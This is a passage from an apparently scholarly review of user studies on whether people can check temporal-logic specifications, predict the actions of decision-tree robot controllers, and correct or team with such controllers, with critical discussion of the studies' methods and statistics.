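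On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, and always answering "valid" would give about 50%, since half of the specifications were valid. The 95% confidence interval for the participants' average runs from about 40% to 50%, so they did better than random guessing but no better than someone who always answered "valid".

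Participants also leaned toward approving specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for those that allowed blue to lose. The gap between right and wrong answers was large in both cases (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged one-line checks that a language model had written for short programs. They judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

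### Training and confidence

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered the rating when a participant's explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. More educated participants also scored higher in the main analysis, though a simpler test of education alone found no significant relationship.

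Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, too small to help anyone decide which answers to trust. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were highly confident overall, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. They were more confident than the other participants but only somewhat more accurate.

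Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods don't usually check specifications by eye. They suggest that people who look for ways around rules for a living, such as auditors, might do better.

### Showing the work

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve performance by having people work through examples before they answered, an approach teachers call active learning. Their 55 participants came mostly from the same volunteer pool. The game was simpler, with one blue player who had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Red players again stood still. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time as either valid or invalid.

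Participants in two of the groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. They had to draw three paths that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met the specification and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | People | Gave up | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
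| No drawing | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures exclude the eight people who gave up. Another four participants thought aloud, and the researchers analyzed them separately. Overall accuracy was 65%. Every group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another. With 13 to 15 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. Drawing made people take longer and improved accuracy modestly at best. Hurley and colleagues consider 60 to 70% accuracy unacceptable for most real uses.

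Drawing three winning paths is also weak evidence that a specification is valid. If one in ten of the permitted paths loses, three paths picked at random will all win 73% of the time. A person who picks paths by looking for ways to win, as most people would, will miss the losing paths even more often.

Many participants could not reliably draw a path that met the specification. Without feedback, 34% of the paths violated it, although some people submitted very short, meaningless paths so they could move on. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%.

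Some correct answers probably came from misreading the specification. Among participants without feedback who judged an invalid specification, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn a permitted path than those who answered correctly. Many of those who correctly answered "invalid" had evidently found a losing path that the specification ruled out. The percentage of correct answers therefore overstates how well participants understood the specifications.

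One participant described a better strategy. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checked whether a robot that couldn't get caught could still run out of time. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for such cases, or having software find and display them.

A group at Brown University has since built a tool that lets people check formulas against concrete cases (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). A language model turns an English description into several candidate formulas, and the tool looks for example behaviors on which the candidates disagree. The user accepts or rejects these examples until one formula or none is left. With this tool, novices matched trained participants on temporal logic. Users judge behaviors, so the result is weak evidence of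 whether they could read the final formula. No other group appears to have repeated either capture-the-flag experiment.

### Misreadings of short formulas

Some of the trouble starts with single operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a related notation that counts steps instead of measuring time. They began the study after a roboticist giving a short introduction to the notation made a mistake that nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. Between 2020 and 2022 they surveyed three classes of students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the notation before.

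Most of the formulas were very short, such as "Red until Blue", which means that a red light stays on until a blue one comes on, and that the blue one must eventually come on. About half of the 57 students surveyed in 2021 missed the second requirement when they translated such formulas into English. Another common mistake was to read "if Red, then Red three steps later" as a rule that applies at every step. Without "always" in front, it applies only to the first step.

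Someone used to robot controllers could easily make this second mistake. A robot checks a rule such as "if an obstacle is ahead, turn" again at every step, so the "always" is implicit. As a temporal-logic specification, the same sentence would apply only at the moment the robot starts.

The 2021 students made errors in 23% of their translations from formulas into English, and the researchers in 15%. Writing formulas from English descriptions was much harder, with error rates of 47% for the students and 28% for the researchers. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon (2025) examines data on errors of this kind using pragmatics, the part of linguistics that deals with what words convey beyond their literal meaning.

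Siu and colleagues' participants were right 45% of the time when they judged all the permitted plans at once. People did much better when they judged a single case. Greenman and colleagues showed people one sequence of states and asked whether it satisfied a formula, and about 11% of the 728 answers showed one of the misreadings that the researchers had catalogued. Booth and colleagues' participants were right 92.6% of the time when they applied a formula to one situation.

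These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Greenman and colleagues' readers had all studied the notation and chose between two answers instead of three. Still, the gap is large, and there is good reason to expect one. A reader can judge a single sequence by following it from beginning to end, but to judge a specification, the reader has to think up the sequences first, including those that nobody would want the robot to follow. When Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the survey data, they found that even with single sequences, people had more trouble recognizing a mismatch than a match.

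### Did size matter?

Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with simpler specifications. They measured a formula's size by its number of symbols (17 to 49) and by the depth of its syntax tree (2 to 4), meaning how deeply its parts are nested. Neither measure significantly predicted correct answers. Hurley and colleagues used longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols and depths of 3 to 5, and again found no significant effect, though four of their participants complained specifically about nesting.

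This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. In the 2023 data, Siu and colleagues noticed a slight trend toward more wrong answers for larger specifications, and they think stronger influences may have hidden an effect. Their 62 participants gave 1,860 answers, but size varied only between cases, and there were only 60 cases. Those cases also differed in their maps and in whether the specification was valid.

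The range of formula lengths was also narrow by the standards of real robots. The longest formula in the 2023 experiment had nearly three times as many symbols as the shortest, but Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Pooling the two experiments would widen the range to 17–97 symbols, but it would mix two different games. People did better with the longer formulas of 2024, almost certainly because the game was easier and they had fewer answers to choose from.

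The task may also have been too hard for size to make much difference. If people either knew the answer to a case or guessed evenly among the three options, an average accuracy of 45% means that they knew the answer in about 18% of cases. They would then have been mostly guessing whatever the size, so accuracy had little room to fall.

The results show that length was not the main obstacle, since the shortest specifications were not much easier to check than the longest. A designer who cut a specification from 49 symbols to 17 would have little reason to expect that people could then check it.

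Symbol counts may also fail to measure what makes this task difficult. On an open grid, a robot that can move in four directions or stay put has 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, or about 10²¹. Each added constraint makes the formula longer but usually rules out some of these sequences. A specification that named the robot's square at every step would be very long, but anyone could check it by tracing one path on the map. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to vary the formula's length independently of the number of plans it permits.

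Unlike a specification, the foraging robot's three rules allow only one path from a given starting point on a given map if they leave nothing to chance, and a patient reader could trace that path. But approving the robot for every starting point and map still means considering many paths, however short the rules are.

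## Predicting the next action of a decision-tree controller

Predicting a controller's action in one situation is much easier than checking every plan that a specification allows, and it is close to what Lipton meant by simulating a model. Between 2020 and 2026, two research groups asked people to make such predictions for controllers learned through reinforcement learning. The controllers were mostly decision trees, and the researchers mostly compared them with another kind of model.

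### From a learned controller to a readable tree

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) ran the earliest of these experiments for *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning*. They compared how interpretable people found a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. People found the tree and the list more interpretable than the network (p < 0.001). The experiment compared kinds of model, so it can't show whether people would find a smaller tree easier than a larger one. Members of the same group at the Georgia Institute of Technology extended the work in two later experiments, one with driving controllers and one with written explanations.

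Reinforcement learning usually improves a controller through many tiny adjustments. That suits a neural network, but an ordinary yes-or-no test gives the computer little to adjust, because moving a threshold slightly leaves almost every answer unchanged. A differentiable decision tree gets around this by letting each test answer by degrees:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(**w** · **x** − b)))

Here **x** is the list of sensor readings, **w** gives each reading a weight, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply the answer switches. y is near 1 for a firm yes and near 0 for a firm no. The output blends all the leaves, weighting each by how strongly the tests favor it.

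Such a tree looks like a decision tree when drawn, but a reader would have to use every reading in every test and combine the outputs of all the leaves. Researchers therefore convert it after training by keeping only the reading with the largest weight in each test and making the answer a strict yes or no.

The conversion can change what the robot does. Suppose the foraging robot decides whether to turn by multiplying the nearness of an obstacle by 2 and the heaviness of its load by 1.5, then comparing the sum with a threshold of 1.5. Both readings are between 0 and 1. With a nearness of 0.6 and a load of 0.5, the sum is 1.95. If α is 5, y is about 0.90 and the robot very likely turns. After the conversion, the test uses only the obstacle reading. The result is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is below the threshold, so the robot drives on.

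Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, point out that differences between the learned tree and the converted tree can make the converted tree perform worse. These differences also matter for tests of understanding, because someone could predict every action of the converted tree and still be wrong about the controller that the researchers trained. Paleja and colleagues solve this by converting the tree at every step of training, so the tree being trained is always the one people will read.

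### Driving by hand calculation

Paleja and colleagues designed their trees for machines with continuous outputs, such as a car that has to choose how hard to accelerate. Each leaf therefore contains a short formula. A very small controller of this kind might look like this:

```
gap to the car ahead more than 30 m?
    yes: acceleration = 2.5 − 0.1 × own speed
    no:  acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 3
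```

With a gap of 20 meters, a reader follows the "no" branch and gets 0.1 × 20 − 3 = −1, so the car brakes gently. Predicting this action takes one comparison and a little arithmetic.

Such trees can have the same number of nodes but require very different amounts of arithmetic. Paleja and colleagues start with symmetric trees, in which a tree with eight leaves has seven tests and a reader goes through three of them. Suppose the car has 20 sensor readings and two outputs. If every formula uses all the readings, the leaves contain 8 × 2 × 21 = 336 numbers, and the reader has to do 40 multiplications to predict one step. If every formula uses one reading, the leaves contain 32 numbers and the reader does two multiplications, although the tree still has 15 nodes. For this reason Paleja and colleagues limit how many readings a leaf may use. In a tree they show for landing a simulated spacecraft,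 each test and each formula uses a single reading.

Their trees have 300 to 600 times fewer adjustable numbers than the neural networks in the comparison, and drove as well or better. A tree with 100 numbers would therefore replace a network with 30,000 to 60,000. At ten seconds per multiplication, doing 30,000 multiplications by hand would take more than 83 hours. Volunteers can only finish a tiny network in one session, so an experiment of this kind makes networks seem much easier to simulate than they would be in practice.

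In the experiment, 34 participants worked out a car's acceleration and lane changes by hand from a tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network. They rated the tree easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than the network. The participants had just tried to use the models, so their ratings are better informed than an expert's opinion of a notation, but the ratings still measure only perceived understanding.

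The comparison with the paragraph is more interesting than the one with the network, because a tree and a paragraph can describe exactly the same controller. If readers do better with one, the presentation must be the cause. Paleja and colleagues had readers compare three ways of presenting a controller. They also varied the depth of their trees and the number of readings in each leaf, but only to measure driving performance. No other group appears to have repeated the reader comparison.

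### Trees against text

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, studied text more closely. Their system takes an ordinary-language description of how a car should drive, written by a person without technical training, and turns it into a decision tree. It then improves the tree through reinforcement learning and presents the result as a tree, text or a short program. The text is generated from fixed templates, so it contains the same information as the tree.

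To train the system, the researchers collected 400 driving policies from online workers. Each worker filled in a blank tree "of depth four" with 15 fields, choosing from a fixed list of conditions and actions, and then described the same policy in their own words. A tree with 15 fields has seven tests and eight actions, and each decision takes only three tests, so the researchers were evidently counting levels. Lipton's definition suggests counting the tests per decision instead, which gives a depth of three. Because these conventions differ, two papers can both report trees of depth four when one tree has twice as many leaves as the other.

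In the main experiment, 231 people received explanations of a self-driving car in one of four formats and predicted what the car would do. The car drove on a three-lane highway and sensed the position and velocity of the four nearest vehicles, 16 numbers in all. The trees again had a depth of four.

People predicted the car's actions better with a tree than with text. But they rated the text as more useful, and readers with little computing experience did better with the text.

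The prediction measure combined correctness with confidence. In a simple score of this kind, a reader predicts four actions and rates their confidence in each from 1 to 5. A correct answer adds the confidence rating to the score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Someone who gets three right and one wrong, with a confidence of 5 each time, scores 5 + 5 + 5 − 5 = 10, while someone who gets all four right with a confidence of 2 each time scores 8.

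Scoring predictions by both correctness and confidence is useful because a supervisor who is right but unsure may not act in time, and one who is wrong but sure may do something dangerous. The score penalizes confident mistakes most. But a higher average could come from better predictions or from greater confidence. If readers are right three times out of four, raising their confidence from 3 to 5 raises the average score per answer from 1.5 to 2.5 without any more correct predictions. Telling these cases apart would require reporting accuracy and confidence separately.

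The result for readers with little computing experience also shows why an average can mislead. Suppose 60% of the participants know some programming and score 20 points higher with the tree, while the other 40% score 10 points lower with it. The tree then leads by 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points overall, even though it is worse for 40% of the participants. Tambwekar and colleagues concluded that explanations should be tailored to the reader, and that such a system needs both trees and text.

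### Why preference and performance differ

A person can predict the next action from a tree diagram by following one branch and ignoring the others. This is harder with text. A text that spells out each route through a balanced eight-leaf tree separately has eight sentences with three conditions each, or 24 conditions, while the diagram shows only seven tests. A more compact text can avoid the repetition, but then the reader has to keep track of which "otherwise" belongs to which "if".

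Text is familiar, while a reader who has never seen a decision tree must first learn that each box is a question and the lines lead to the next question. This would explain why less experienced readers did better with text. It may also explain some of the ratings, since people may judge an explanation by how easy it is to start reading, not by how often it leads them to the right answer.

The capture-the-flag experiments fit the pattern only partly. Participants also tended to prefer text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. They were judging every plan that a specification allows, and a tree does not help people think of plans. In Tambwekar and colleagues' experiment, people only had to find the part of the controller that applied to one situation, which a tree makes easy.

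Preferences can still matter, because the trees' advantage in an experiment is no use if operators dislike trees and don't look at them. But the gap weakens evidence that consists only of ratings, such as the students' near-equal scores for behavior trees and state machines. It also makes the ratings in Paleja and colleagues' experiment less conclusive. Participants probably did find a tree easier to simulate than a network, because the network takes far more arithmetic. A small difference in ratings between a tree and a paragraph would be much weaker evidence of how well people predict with each.

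This experiment also kept tree size fixed, so it can't show whether the tree's lead over text would grow or shrink with more leaves. A reader would follow a single branch whether the tree had eight leaves or 64, but the paragraph describing the larger tree would be far longer. One might therefore expect the tree's lead to grow, at least until the drawing no longer fits on a page.

### Ms. Pac-Man

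In the most recent experiments, which first appeared in October 2025, Qian and Zhao trained neural networks to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man and then fitted simpler models to imitate them (*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, 2026). The network first reduces the screen image to 16 numbers, called features. A decision tree fitted this way uses these features to choose an action.

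Thirty people who had studied reinforcement learning saw the tree and the feature values for a situation in the game, and had to say which action the tree would choose. Each did this four times and then rated their trust in the tree. A worked example in the paper shows how little this involves:

1. Feature 12 is 8,494, which is below 14,173, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 531, which is below 2,305, so go left.
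3. Feature 2 is 5,753, which is below 6,695, so go left and choose action 7.

Qian and Zhao also fitted a linear formula and a set of logistic formulas. Applying the linear formula to one of their example situations takes five multiplications, a sum and rounding, and the logistic formulas need several such sums. They gave participants only the tree, partly to keep the mental effort low.

The experiment measured response time, accuracy and trust, but the paper gives no results for any of them. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves people's understanding. Even very high accuracy could not support this conclusion by itself, because the experiment had no baseline in which people used a different model or predicted actions without the tree.

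The chance level is also unclear. The 11% baseline, which assumes guessing among all nine actions, is probably too low. The formulas that imitate the same network cover only four of them, and anyone looking at the tree can see which actions it contains. Guessing among four actions would be right 25% of the time.

A reader could probably do better still by making only the first comparison. Qian and Zhao list ten situations for this network with the action it took in each. The action is 7 in all three where feature 12 is below 14,173, and 6 in all seven where it is above. These ten are only some of the 36 situations they used to build the tree, and others may need more comparisons. But if the test questions resembled these ten, a participant who understood only the first comparison could have scored very well.

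Step prediction with this tree also tests understanding only in a very narrow sense, because the features have no names. A participant can find out that the tree chooses action 7 when feature 12 is small, but not whether feature 12 has anything to do with ghosts, pellets or walls. The participant therefore can't use knowledge of the game to notice a bad decision, or say what would have to change in the game for the tree to choose differently.

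Qian and colleagues show the contrast in their November 2026 paper, which extends the method to a simulated lunar lander whose tree tests physical quantities. In one example the lander is falling quickly and hardly rotating, and three tests of its vertical speed and rotation lead to firing the main engine. This path is as long as the one in the Ms. Pac-Man example, so a node count or a depth limit does not distinguish them. But a reader of the lander tree can see that the engine fires because the lander is falling too fast.

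### Which tree did participants read?

As before, the 50 participants in the November 2026 experiment worked out the choices of a single Ms. Pac-Man tree in four situations and rated their trust in it. The paper presents the answers, times and ratings in charts and gives no averages in the text. The experiment again had no comparison model, and the size of the tree did not vary.

It is also unclear which tree the participants used. According to the paper, the researchers based the four questions on a tree printed in it, whose first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. But each question gives values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and most of these are in the thousands. These values fit the October 2025 tree almost perfectly. In the second question, all three values lead left, as in the worked example, and the answer would be action 7. In the other three, feature 12 is above 14,173,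 so the reader would go right at the first test. The participants probably read the earlier, October 2025 tree, so the results may not be evidence about the new one.

A second problem is that Qian and colleagues measured performance with the full trees but, for legibility, printed only the first three levels of tests, which gives at most eight leaves. The full Ms. Pac-Man tree scores almost exactly as well in the game as the network it imitates. A reader of the printed tree learns only the most common action among the situations grouped at each leaf. At one leaf in their example, that action accounts for 99.7% of more than 76,000 situations, so cutting the tree there loses almost nothing, but other leaves may be much more mixed.

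Researchers are often tempted to report how well a large decision tree performs and how readable a small one looks, although no single tree has both properties. They should measure performance and understanding with the same tree, or report how often the two trees choose different actions.

The same applies to a tree and the network it imitates. Researchers measure fidelity, the share of situations in which the two choose the same action. In the 2025 paper, one tree for another game, RoadRunner, had a fidelity of only 54.7%, although it played better than the network. If the tree itself controls the game or the robot, its low fidelity doesn't matter, because the reader is reading the actual controller. If the network stays in control and the tree serves as an explanation, someone who predicts the tree perfectly will still be wrong about the network's action almost half the time.

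The smallest tree in the 2026 paper shows the risk of using size as a proxy. One learning method produced a Ms. Pac-Man player that took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded situations. The tree that imitates it has a single leaf and 100% fidelity, and anyone could predict its action without error. Qian and colleagues rightly treat this case as uninformative. A controller can be small because it expresses a good strategy compactly or because it has hardly any strategy.

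### A smaller tree or a different kind of model

None of these experiments appears to have given readers both a smaller and a larger decision tree for the same task. The experiments that compare models support the claim that people find trees easier to work through than neural networks, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of tree size.

Predicting an action takes less work with a decision tree than with a neural network of similar size. For a network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and three outputs, a reader has to do 10 × 10 + 10 × 3 = 130 multiplications, because every weight affects the result. A balanced decision tree with 64 leaves has 127 nodes, but a reader needs only six comparisons. People in an experiment can therefore easily predict a tree's actions better than a network's, even if the tree is large. It would be a mistake to attribute that result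 to the tree's size rather than its structure.

Among models of the same kind, size probably has only a modest effect on how well people predict the next action. A balanced tree with 512 leaves has 1,023 nodes, 68 times as many as a tree with eight leaves, but a prediction takes nine tests instead of three. Piltaver and colleagues' experiment with animal-classification trees also suggests a modest effect, since longer paths made people slower at classifying but not less accurate. However, their largest tree had only 20 nodes. With 1,023 nodes, a reader might lose the path between pages, and a tree too large to print would have to be read on a screen, a few nodes at a time.

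An experiment on size would have to keep the controller's behavior fixed. A learned tree with eight leaves and one with 64 will usually play or drive differently, and readers may do better with one because its strategy is more familiar. A researcher could instead write the same controller in a short and a long version, for example by adding tests whose outcome never matters. Automatic design already produces such pairs. Jones and colleagues' evolved frisbee controller, a behavior tree, had 134 nodes originally and 9 after simplification, with identical behavior. If one group of people predicted the robot's next action from the long version and another group from the short one, the difference in their accuracy would measure the effect of size separately from that of strategy, although part of it would come from redundancy, which readers can learn to skip.

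## Correcting a controller and working alongside it

In the decision-tree experiments, people predicted a controller's next action. Designers and operators usually need to use such a prediction to notice a wrong decision, change the controller or choose their own next move. People who predict well may not do these jobs well, and the largest test of this used a model that estimates apartment prices.

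### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on an online work platform. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a weighted sum of facts about each apartment. The small version used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

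The large version used six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model. Some saw the weights, and others saw only which inputs the model used. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided among five groups. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, in the version of the paper published in 2021, give the average errors for ten ordinary apartments:

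| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their own estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
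| No model | | | $331,000 |

With the weights visible, people's predictions were about twice as far off for the large model as for the small one. People who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none. In the experiments on rules and decision trees, where a reader can skip the parts that don't apply, size mostly affected how long people took.

Better prediction did not lead to better estimates. People with the small visible model followed its advice no more closely than people with the large hidden one. The four groups with a model were about equally accurate, and all four would have done better by copying the model's price.

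The researchers also included two odd apartments to see who would notice a mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The small model priced it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but a good estimate would have been much lower, because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and doesn't account for how little space is left.

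People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price. The published analysis implies a difference of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.9 standard deviations for the small visible model's advantage in prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, showed the same pattern, with a larger difference of about 0.34 standard deviations in catching the mistake. The number of inputs had a less consistent effect on catching the mistake (p = 0.29, 0.045 and 0.001 in the first three experiments), and the researchers did not consider this effect strong.

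They suggested two reasons why visible weights might hurt. People who accurately predicted the model's price had just written down a price that was too high, and may have stuck to it. They may also have been so focused on the model's numbers that they missed what was strange about the apartment. In the third experiment, 999 people gave their own price for every apartment before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, used only the small model and didn't ask people to guess its price. Visible weights still hurt, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so guessing the model's price can't have been the whole cause. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups no longer differed significantly.

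An operator could make the same kind of mistake with a robot. Suppose the foraging robot's sensor misidentifies a stone as food. An operator concentrating on the three rules will correctly predict that the robot goes to the nest, but may not look at what it is carrying.

Visible weights did help the researchers themselves. They could see from the large weight on bathrooms which apartments the model would overprice, and they used this to build their test cases. A designer with time to search for bad cases is therefore better placed to find them than a participant who sees one case after another. The participants were also members of the public, and the model gave a single answer instead of acting repeatedly. No one appears to have repeated these experiments with a robot controller.

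### Working with a robot whose tree is on screen

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested people working with a simulated robot in the building game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and crafted parts, and the person had to assemble a house of 89 pieces. The robot's controller consisted of two small decision trees, each with three tests and four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that to choose the robot's next job. The researchers wrote both trees by hand and, as the house progressed, replaced the one that chose jobs.

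In the first experiment, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase naming the robot's current job, or the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted the game and asked nine multiple-choice questions, divided equally among three topics:

- what was happening, such as how much wood was in the chest
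- how the robot decided, such as whether it took account of what the person was doing
- what it would do next, or what the person would have to do to make it chop wood

The explanations made no significant difference on the first topic, since people could already see both players' screens. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand how the robot decided, and the tree helped more. Only the tree significantly improved answers about what the robot would do. On those questions, the kind of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between people, a modest effect.

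The second experiment tested whether this knowledge made teams faster. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once with each kind of explanation. Their solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as an experienced player would expect, so reading about it took experts more time than it saved. The tree gave viewers the most knowledge of the robot, but neither group built faster with it. Builders still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no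 explanation.

These results come from small groups, and the researchers divided people into experts and novices after seeing their solo times. "Expert" here means a fast builder, so an engineer who reads decision trees every day but rarely plays Minecraft would have counted as a novice, and might have used the tree quite differently.

Paleja and colleagues varied how much of the controller they showed, but not the size of the trees. Half of the participants saw explanations of both trees, and the other half saw an explanation of only the one that chose the robot's jobs. Experts were significantly faster with the partial explanation, while novices showed no significant difference. Even 14 nodes, with the active branches highlighted, may be too much to read while building a house. Highlighting spares people the work of tracing a branch, so the experts' slowdown with the full explanation probably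 came mostly from looking away from the game.

### Letting people edit the tree

Part of the trouble in Minecraft was that people could use what they learned to adapt to the robot but not to change its rules. Two years later, in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) extended their work to a robot that people could reprogram. They used Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which a person and a computer-controlled cook make soup together.

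The group had found that cooks trained by existing methods tended to work on their own. In one kitchen, two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408, while two that worked separately scored 306. A trained cook would do about as well as the programs that worked separately. In another kitchen, when a person tried to pass it ingredients across a counter, it froze for most of the game. People who could read and edit the cook's rules might be able to teach it to share.

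The researchers therefore trained the cook's controller as a decision tree. Small trees were hard to train, so they started with large ones and then pruned them without changing their behavior. For example, if a branch has already established that the battery is above 50%, a later test for a level above 30% is unnecessary, and a program can remove it. The tree chose among whole tasks, such as getting an onion, and a separate planning program worked out the steps. This kept the trees smaller but put some of the robot's behavior outside them. Each leaf held a set of probabilities instead of a single action. Paleja and colleagues thought single actions might be easier to understand, but trees built that way performed worse in training.

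In a study of fifty people, those who could edit the tree between games improved significantly as a team over repeated games, and did better than those who could only look at a tree. Teams did even better with controllers that people couldn't read, which were easier to train. Every approach scored below a simple hand-written program for cooperating.

Editing the tree evidently let people use it in a way that looking at it did not. But a person can also improve a controller without understanding it, by changing something, playing again and keeping the change if the score goes up. Asking people to predict the effect of each edit before the next game would show how much of the improvement came from understanding.

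### Tuning a flying robot by hand

The most concrete case of designers correcting a computer-generated controller comes from an earlier paper, *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues, 2014). They evolved a behavior tree for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing robot that had to find a window in a room and fly through it. The first-generation trees averaged about 5,000 nodes. When two trees scored equally well, the search preferred the smaller one, and after 150 generations the best tree had 32 nodes. Removing the nodes that had no effect left eight.

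For comparison, the researchers wrote their own tree, which has 22 nodes according to the paper's text and 26 according to its results table. In simulation, the DelFly got through the window from 88% of 250 starting positions with the evolved tree and 82% with the researchers' tree. On the real robot, neither tree worked at first. The real DelFly turned more tightly and responded faster than the simulated one, drafts pushed it around near the window, and the real room was smaller.

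The researchers began by adjusting the final approach to the window, but this did not help. Where the robot started its approach depended on how it had avoided the walls earlier, so the part of the tree that seemed to be failing was not the only part they needed to change. They then divided the tree into its three behaviors (turning slightly by default, turning sharply away from walls, and turning the other way on detecting a window) and made each one resemble its simulated version:

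- They changed the threshold for detecting a window so that the real window would trigger it but other parts of the room seldom would.
- They had the robot turn away from walls at about 2.5 meters instead of 4, to suit the smaller room.
- They widened its turns to match the simulation.

This took three flights of about three minutes each. Tuning the larger, hand-written tree the same way took eight flights. In the final tests, the robot succeeded in 14 of 26 flights with the evolved tree and 12 of 26 with the hand-written one. The gap of eight percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +35 points, so the flights don't show which tree was better.

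The tuning times seem to favor the smaller tree, but there is only one tree of each size. A larger tree also has more thresholds to set, so it could take longer to tune even if people understood both equally well. The number of thresholds seems the more likely explanation, because the researchers took longer to tune the tree they had written themselves and presumably knew best.

Scheper and colleagues' success shows that people who know the robot, the simulator and the meaning of every node can read an evolved eight-node tree well enough to repair it. They did not give the tree to an outside engineer or try to tune a neural network by hand. Jones and colleagues' improvement of their evolved swarm controller has the same limitation.

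### Building trees with an assistant

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, February 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 60 people, mostly engineering and computing students and professional programmers, built behavior trees in an editor. Each participant had 15 minutes for each of three tasks with a simulated robot, such as setting a table or sorting trash. They had only a manual editor for one task, an AI assistant that suggested whole trees for another, and an assistant with one component missing for the third.

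On a scale from 0 (the score of a tree that does nothing) to 100 (the best score any participant achieved), people averaged 30 with the manual editor and 91 with the full assistant. The assistant working alone from the participants' goals averaged 88, so people added about three points, a small but significant gain.

The experiment did not test whether participants understood the trees. They could see from a simulator and a running score whether a tree worked, so they could accept a suggestion without reading it. The score also penalized every node and greater depth, on the assumption that large trees are harder to follow. It can't provide evidence for that assumption, because a smaller tree that worked equally well would score higher even if no one could follow it.

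Participants' scores and comments indirectly suggest how well they read the trees. Scores were about four points higher for each step in familiarity with behavior trees on a five-point scale, and they rose by about seven points from one task to the next. Several participants wrote that behavior trees, or Fallback nodes in particular, took time to grasp, although good solutions needed only about 15 nodes.

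Some participants turned down a suggested tree that already solved the task, said they could do better themselves, and then failed to find any solution. They may have misread the tree or distrusted the assistant. Styrud and colleagues emphasize trust, and comments from participants who had received bad suggestions support this explanation. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the score and the simulator, showing people working and faulty trees, and asking which ones they would run.

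## Scores that stand in for human readers

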